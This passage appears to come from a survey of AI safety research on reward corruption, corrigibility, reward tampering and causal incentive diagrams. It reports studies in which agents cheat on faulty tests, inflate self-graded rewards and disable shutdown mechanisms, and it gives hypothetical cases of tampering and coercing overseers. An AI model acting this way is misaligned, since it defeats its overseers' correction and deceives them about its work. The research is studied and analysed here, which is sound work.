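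Some assumption about corruption is therefore necessary, but a modest one isn't enough. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues next assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are common and that the agent can move around freely. An agent that maximises observed reward can still miss almost all the true reward, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its long-run regret can reach 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. More surprisingly, an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly if it has no way to tell which readings are false.

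Information about a state from other states does help. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward for being in the shower only while it is there, where its sensor is broken. If it can also ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful, it can compare the answer with the sensor's false reading. When at most q states give false information, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can check from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough because at least three of them must be right.

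Learning values from stories or from careful human evaluations does well by this test. Learning from a person's actions is borderline, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states. The majority vote also depends on most sources being reliable. If a person has a consistent bias, asking that person in five different rooms gives the same wrong answer each time.

When cross-checking isn't possible, an agent can optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of always choosing the state with the highest. If good states are common and only 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06.

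Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. The results below are averages over 100 runs of a million steps each. Softmax Q-learning is a version of Q-learning that chooses actions more randomly.

| Agent | Observed reward, one goal | True reward, one goal | Observed reward, four goals | True reward, four goals |
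|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning appeared to do very well when judged only by observed reward. With four goals, the quantilising agents earned about 80 times as much true reward as Q-learning, but their results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed there. With one goal, they did poorly at the theory's recommended threshold of 0.8. Quantilising works when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but designers may not know whether they do. The general version is also impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

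### Three routes to corrigibility

Since agents may have reasons to resist shutdown, designers would like to remove those reasons. Everitt, Lea and Hutter describe three approaches.

Indifference changes the reward so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding shutdown. For example, the designers could give it as much reward for shutting down as it expected to receive by continuing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this can be fragile. In one of his examples, the agent receives this compensation once it reaches a place where people can press the shutdown button. If avoiding the place slightly lowers the agent's reward, it goes there and accepts shutdown. If avoiding the place slightly raises its reward, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts, it never goes there. A large fixed reward for shutting down causes a different problem, because it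 gives even an agent that works properly an incentive to shut down.

Ignorance means building an agent that acts as if shutdown will never happen. Q-learning already comes close to this, since it assumes the agent will always be free to act optimally. Such an agent has no reason to stop people from using its off switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. It might break the switch by accident, much as an ignorant agent might damage its own software.

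The third approach makes the agent uncertain about its reward, so that the agent can learn about that reward from a person's decision to switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot whose goal is to maximise a person's utility but which doesn't know exactly what the person wants. The robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

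Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because they will block the action whenever it is harmful. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even though it expects the action to be good.

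Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, which is still better than the 2 from acting at once. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth only 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.5, so the robot will bypass the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off with a more realistic pattern of errors, in which people seldom get important decisions wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

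Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to do anything useful. The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### Is ignoring a mistaken order a feature or a bug?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues more generally that robots should sometimes disobey. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders as evidence about what the person wants. If the second robot has a correct model of the person, it does at least as well on average, and it does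 better whenever the person sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

Carey objects that people need an off switch most when the robot's model is wrong. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. The risky action then looks better to it whatever the person says, and it ignores an order to shut down. The person then loses 50 in 5% of cases, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the robot isn't worth having, however the person gives orders.

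If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and switch off a faulty robot that disobeys, which raises the average result to 0.9. Even this fails if the robot can take a route where the shutdown command doesn't work.

The two papers disagree less than the words "feature" and "bug" suggest. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out something people care about, and they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience. Their argument works well for everyday instructions, where mistakes do little harm and the robot can learn from them. Carey's argument is stronger for an emergency stop, because a safeguard shouldn't depend on the component whose failure it guards against.

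*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It shows that an assistant can watch what a person does and still be unsure of the person's goal, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, someone who fills a kettle may want tea or coffee, and the assistant can't tell which, however much it trusts that person's judgment.

### An agent that prefers its world to end

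The survey's example of an agent that does best by dying depends on death counting as a reward of 0. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, trace that 0 to the probabilities AIXI gives to all possible next percepts, which can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no percepts and therefore no reward.

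If the agent expects a reward of 0.7 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, and its discount factor is 0.9, staying alive is worth 7 and dying is worth 0. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0, and staying alive is worth −0.3 per step, or −3 in total. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers it. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change what most agents prefer, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values fall.

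This looks unreliable as a tripwire. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that its present course won't kill it, although it may still believe that some untried action would. The trick also assumes that the agent sees nothing bad about destroying other things while destroying itself.

### Do trained systems seek reward?

All these arguments assume an agent whose objective is reward or some other explicit goal. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that training needn't produce such an agent. Reward changes a network's parameters and so strengthens whatever led to the reward. A robot that earns reward for cleaning may end up caring about clean rooms, or may merely have a habit of sweeping. If it cares about clean rooms, it has little use for a sensor that falsely reports them and, by the goal-preservation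 argument, has a reason to avoid tampering.

Turner's objection undermines the inference from "trained with reward" to "maximises reward", but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. A system that aims at reward would also do well in training, and would do better than one that pursues the intended task wherever the reward function is wrong. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence that training can push systems this way. A policy trained with a score or balance in view learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of its real task, including in areas it hadn't trained on. This is closer to gaming than to tampering, and the displayed number isn't the training signal, but the result suggests that a system can learn to pursue a measure of success in general.

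Africa and Ting ran an experiment closer to tampering. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news. In one condition, each model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality.

On summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. The model overrated its summaries by about 0.92 when its grades affected its reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so not all of the inflation came from the incentive. This counts as tampering because the model controlled the source of its reward, although the researchers gave it that control. The result doesn't refute Turner, because training would strengthen a habit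 of giving high grades whether or not the model wanted reward.

Examples of reward gaming are easier to find. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

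Among agents in teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Most of this is gaming, although Vaid's count of cheats also includes any agent that edited the test file, which would be tampering with the check. The models weren't being trained during the experiments, so no reward was changing them. Many agents cited the earlier acceptance as their reason, which suggests they took it as permission. The teammate's code also showed them how to pass. Agents could have cheated for either of these reasons without wanting reward.

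The pattern may extend beyond experiments. In a 2026 incident, misbehaviour spread through a large group of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the affected agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

Resistance to shutdown has appeared in experiments too. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. One did so in up to 97% of trials under some conditions, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on how the researchers worded and placed the instruction.

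The argument about self-preservation predicts this behavior, which is neither gaming nor tampering because the models did not exploit or alter their reward. But a model that had only learned to overcome obstacles would behave the same way, and this simpler explanation fits the strong effect of wording at least as well as a stable preference for staying on does.

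## Incentives defined on causal diagrams

In his later work, Everitt and his co-authors mostly studied what a system would gain by influencing each part of its surroundings if it pursued a given objective well, rather than which goals a trained system ends up with. This method began with the technical report that Everitt and Hutter wrote as a companion to the survey.

Everitt and Hutter considered three ways to give an agent reward and drew a causal graph of each, with nodes for variables and arrows for direct influences. They then examined each node. For a function, such as the reward function, they asked whether the designers could have written it wrongly and whether the agent could change it. For a signal, such as a camera image, they asked whether it could be misleading and whether the agent could alter it.

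In the simplest setup, the designers write the reward function in advance and never update it. Everitt and Hutter imagine a program that manages a computer system and detects that one variable in memory always matches its reward. The program raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it.

Alternatively, a person can give the rewards directly. This avoids having to write a reward function, but it gives the agent an incentive to influence the person. A household robot might take its owner's vinyl records hostage and break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. Encrypting the remote control the owner uses to give rewards and requiring a fingerprint would not prevent this.

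Finally, the agent can learn its reward function from data that people keep providing. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a city lets an AI system manage its water, traffic and budget according to feedback that residents submit online. The system discovers that it can submit feedback too, and soon approves everything it does. Everitt and Hutter still preferred this arrangement, because people can keep correcting the reward function while the agent uses it to evaluate imagined futures. All three examples are hypothetical, and designers can't use the method to determine which failure is likely.

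The report also defines misalignment as the expected gap between the agent's utility and its designers' utility. Everitt and Hutter proved that

value to the designers ≥ value by the agent's own measure − misalignment

A capable agent with little misalignment will be useful. A badly misaligned system can also be useful, as long as it is too weak to pursue its own goal to extremes. Everitt and Hutter thought most AI systems of the time were like this.

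### Judging the future by today's reward function

In 2019 Everitt and Hutter replaced the report with a paper on reward tampering, which they later revised with two colleagues for the journal *Synthese*. The revised version, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), distinguishes between changing the reward function and feeding it false information.

Their running example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts with the wrong settings, +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also step on tiles that flip either setting between −1 and +1.

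At time k, a standard agent tries to maximise

Σ R(S_t; θ_t), summed over all later times t

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and θ_t is the settings of the reward function at that time. It does best by flipping the diamond setting to +1 and collecting everything. Current-reward-function optimisation changes one symbol:

Σ R(S_t; θ_k), summed over all later times t

The agent now judges every future state by the settings it has when it chooses. Suppose two rocks and one diamond are within reach, and the current settings are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A standard agent could flip the diamond setting to +1 and get a reward of 3 per step for having all three objects in the goal area. By the current settings, that state is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 for the rocks alone, so this agent gains nothing by flipping the setting.

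As with the 2016 agents, there is a "realistic" variant and an "ignorant" one. The realistic variant predicts that if it passes the user, it will later collect only the diamond, which is worth −1 under its current settings. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks.

The ignorant variant doesn't anticipate the change to its reward function, so it makes no special effort to avoid the user. After the correction, it evaluates outcomes by the new reward function, so it abandons the rocks and gathers diamonds. Because it changes its plans whenever its reward function changes, people can correct it, but it may waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and then pushing them out again.

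Both variants can still gain from false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and an unchanged reward function will count them as diamonds. Bill Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the image. An agent that taped up the pictures still has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. But Hibbard's proposal works only if the reward function can read those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are spread across a neural network.

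A different approach, familiar from the off-switch game, has the agent learn the intended reward function from what people do and say. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to it. The designers have to specify that relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction, much as Carey's faulty robot did. This problem is more serious than the amount of computation required, which Rohin Shah saw as the design's only drawback when he called it "the clear winner" in his Alignment Newsletter review of the 2018 report.

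### Four kinds of incentive

The reward-tampering paper relies on causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with squares for decisions, diamonds for utilities and circles for everything else. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. All other arrows show causal influence, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point.

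*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define four concepts for an agent that makes a single decision. In a later introduction for general readers, Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the concepts with Mr Jones, who wants green grass. He decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and seeing whether his newspaper has arrived.

| Concept | A variable has it if | For Mr Jones |
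|---|---|---|
| Value of information | knowing it before deciding would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve | forecast, weather |
| Response incentive | a change to it would sometimes change the decision, under every optimal policy | forecast, weather |
| Value of control | being able to set it would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve | forecast, weather, grass |
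| Instrumental control incentive | the decision can affect utility by influencing it | grass |

The newspaper has none of these, because it doesn't affect the grass or carry information about it. To calculate the value of information, suppose it rains on half of all days, and watering is worth 10 on a dry day, −4 on a wet one, and not watering is worth 0. Without a forecast, Mr Jones should always water, for an average of 3. With a perfect forecast, he waters only on dry days and averages 5, so the forecast is worth 2.

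Whether a response incentive is good depends on the variable. Designers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button, but they don't want a university's grade predictor to respond to an applicant's race. The predictor may do so even if race isn't one of its inputs. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences later grades, and the school is one of the predictor's inputs. Every optimal predictor may then respond to race through the school. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive, but presumably makes the predictions less accurate.

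Everitt and colleagues proved that an instrumental control incentive on a variable can exist only if the diagram contains a path that follows the arrows from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. This holds whatever the probabilities and utilities are. When there is such a path, some probabilities and utilities produce the incentive, but the actual ones might not, so the diagram alone can't prove that the incentive exists.

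An earlier definition didn't require the path to start at the decision. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues said an agent has an "intervention incentive" on anything it would benefit from controlling. By that definition, Mr Jones has an incentive to control the weather. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. They added the requirement that the agent's decision can influence the variable.

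The older concept is now called value of control. It is still useful because a diagram includes only the causal routes its designers thought of, and an agent may find others. For example, someone found that certain sequences of moves in a *Super Mario* game make the game run arbitrary code. Value of control helps designers decide what to protect in case the diagram is incomplete, though an instrumental control incentive is a better guide to what the agent will do if the diagram is right.

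### A recommender that changes opinions

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because users click on what interests them. Posts also affect users' opinions, which affect clicks. The path from posts through opinions to clicks passes the test, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The system can show a user either 100 balanced posts or 100 polarising ones.

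| Posts | Clicks if the user kept their original opinions | Clicks with the opinions the posts produce |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30 | 30 |
| Polarising | 25 | 40 |

A system that maximises actual clicks shows the polarising posts and gets 40 clicks. To check whether the system gains by changing the user's opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of its decision, one that affects only opinions and one that affects everything else. If the first copy is switched to "balanced" while the second stays on "polarising", the user sees polarising posts but has the opinions that balanced posts would have produced, and clicks fall from 40 to 25. Because switching the first copy changes the number of clicks, the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

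To remove the incentive to change the user's opinions, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The balanced posts then score 30 and the polarising ones 25, so the system chooses the balanced ones. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it keeps showing people things they like.

The fix depends on how the model that predicts clicks is trained. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts have already polarised, its predictions will include the effect the designers wanted to leave out. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

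Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same. If the polarising posts appealed slightly more to the original user and scored 31, the system would show them and change the user's opinions as a side effect. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), added the concept of an impact incentive to cover such cases.

The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is. It would look the same if changed opinions brought in one extra click instead of fifteen. Designers who want to know which incentive to deal with first also need data.

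Designers can also break a path at a different point. Suppose an AI system earns reward for correct predictions and people act on what it predicts. Its forecast that a company will go bankrupt could come true by scaring off investors. Stuart Armstrong's solution is to toss a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns reward if it is correct. Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram for each case to show that the system has no reason to influence events when its answer is read, and no means of doing so when it isn't. This means people can't use some of the answers.

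Carey and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, according to FHI, the Oxford institute where Carey then worked. In 2022 they and Sebastian Farquhar generalised the fix for the recommender, calling the result "path-specific objectives". Designers mark some parts of the world as delicate, such as users' preferences or the training data, and reward the agent only for effects that don't pass through them. Carey reports that this slowed a recommender's changes to its users' preferences, but only in a toy model. Using the method on a real service requires data on how the system changes people's preferences, or on how those preferences would have developed without it, and such data may be expensive to collect.

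### Finding the right diagram

The analysis depends on an accurate diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this requires knowing the causal relations beforehand, though they note that many of these follow from the designers' own choices. A team that rewards clicks, for example, knows there is an arrow from clicks to reward, but is much less likely to know how a month of posts affects what people believe.

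Shah had raised a deeper version of this worry about the 2018 report. Suppose a person wakes up refreshed and thinks more clearly than the night before. One could say that sleep changed the person's policy, or that the policy stayed the same and takes tiredness as an input. Both fit the facts, but a guarantee about agents that don't try to change their policies covers only one of them. The reward-tampering paper has the same weakness, since its rocks-and-diamonds grid contains tampering only because the designers decided that certain tiles count as the reward function.

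*Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in the working group, partly addresses this by giving a causal test for whether a system contains an agent. Roughly, an agent is something that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. If someone swapped the wires for heating and cooling, a thermostat would keep following the same fixed rule, whereas a person using the controls would soon learn to press the other button. The test replaces some of the modeller's judgement with an experiment, although the modeller must still choose which variables to include.

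The same paper helps with analysing systems that have several adapting parts. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor adapts to get good scores, and the critic adapts to predict reward. Under the single-decision test, the actor has no incentive to control the world, yet it behaves as if it had one, because the critic's scores reflect what will happen in the world. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the test is safe to use only if nothing else in the system would adapt to the change under consideration.

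Causal diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relations that change over time. If a recommender gains the ability to message users after deployment, the original diagram will lack the arrows for the effects of those messages. This limitation matters more for agents that look for new tools than for the click predictors of 2021.

One result suggests that capable agents might supply the causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must learn the causal structure of its environment to do well under a wide enough range of changes. Suppose a delivery robot puts up its rain cover whenever the pavement is wet. This works until the city starts washing the streets. To cope with both situations, the robot has to know that rain wets the pavement and that a wet pavement doesn't cause rain.

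Carey gives two reasons why this may not help designers much. No real system copes with every possible change, so none needs a complete causal model. And whatever a network has learned may be spread over millions of parameters, where people can't easily read or edit it.

### From proofs to trained systems

In his thesis, Carey fairly assesses a method he helped invent. He says it succeeded in organising ideas, since it brought concerns about manipulation, tampering and shutdown into one framework. He calls it a partial success as a tool for building safer systems, and notes that few researchers had tried the concepts in practical experiments.

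He also identifies a measurement problem. The 25 clicks in the recommender example come from a user who sees polarising posts but has the opinions that balanced posts would have produced. Nobody can observe that user, because the same person can't see both sets of posts at the same moment. Researchers can apply the path test without this figure, but they need it to estimate the incentive's strength, so they must make further assumptions or find definitions they can test.

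Carey therefore recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts only where they help, as he and Everitt do in their work on shutdown. They show that an AI system won't harm its overseer if the system obeys shutdown instructions, it takes care that shutting down does no damage, and the overseer is vigilant enough to give the instruction when needed. Each condition depends on exactly how one variable responds to another, which the presence or absence of an arrow can't show.

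Some researchers have since used the concepts to design training methods. *MONA* (2025) presents a method to stop an agent from setting up a reward hack several steps in advance, for instance by hiding a file early on that will inflate its score later. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded only for the immediate result of each action and for the overseer's approval of where that action is likely to lead. A theorem based on instrumental control incentives shows that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The method still depends on the overseer's judgement, because the agent can gain by making a bad action look promising, and persuasive systems are better at doing this.

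A 2024 paper by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues applies these ideas to language models, linking a causal definition of intention to behaviour that researchers can observe in the models. A related test is whether an agent would act differently if its decision no longer affected some variable. The click-maximising recommender would switch to balanced posts if users' opinions could not be changed, which shows that it chose polarising posts in order to change those opinions.

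In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), the language model draws the diagram itself. Before acting, it lists its possible actions, its objectives and the outside factors that matter, and connects them with arrows. It then uses the diagram to choose an action, and revises the diagram as it learns more. People can inspect the diagram, which is an advantage over unstructured reasoning. But a model that misunderstands its situation will draw the wrong arrows, and nothing guarantees that its actions will follow from the diagram. The diagram helps the model think carefully here, but doesn't prove anything about its incentives.

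In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt, use the diagrams to prove a limit on training. They ask whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. Nobody measures sunshine, so no feedback can depend on it directly.

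If evaluators infer sunshine from the temperature and are always right during training, an honest system and one that predicts the evaluators' verdict will give identical answers and earn identical rewards. If the thermometer later jams at a high reading on a cloudy day, the honest system will report cloud and the other will report sunshine. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system, even if the feedback is perfect.

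The theorem rules out only certainty, so training might still produce honest systems most of the time. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the system. Carey had suggested testing whether leading systems contain causal models and working out how to extract them. For this problem, researchers would also have to distinguish a system's beliefs about the weather from its beliefs about what the evaluators will conclude.
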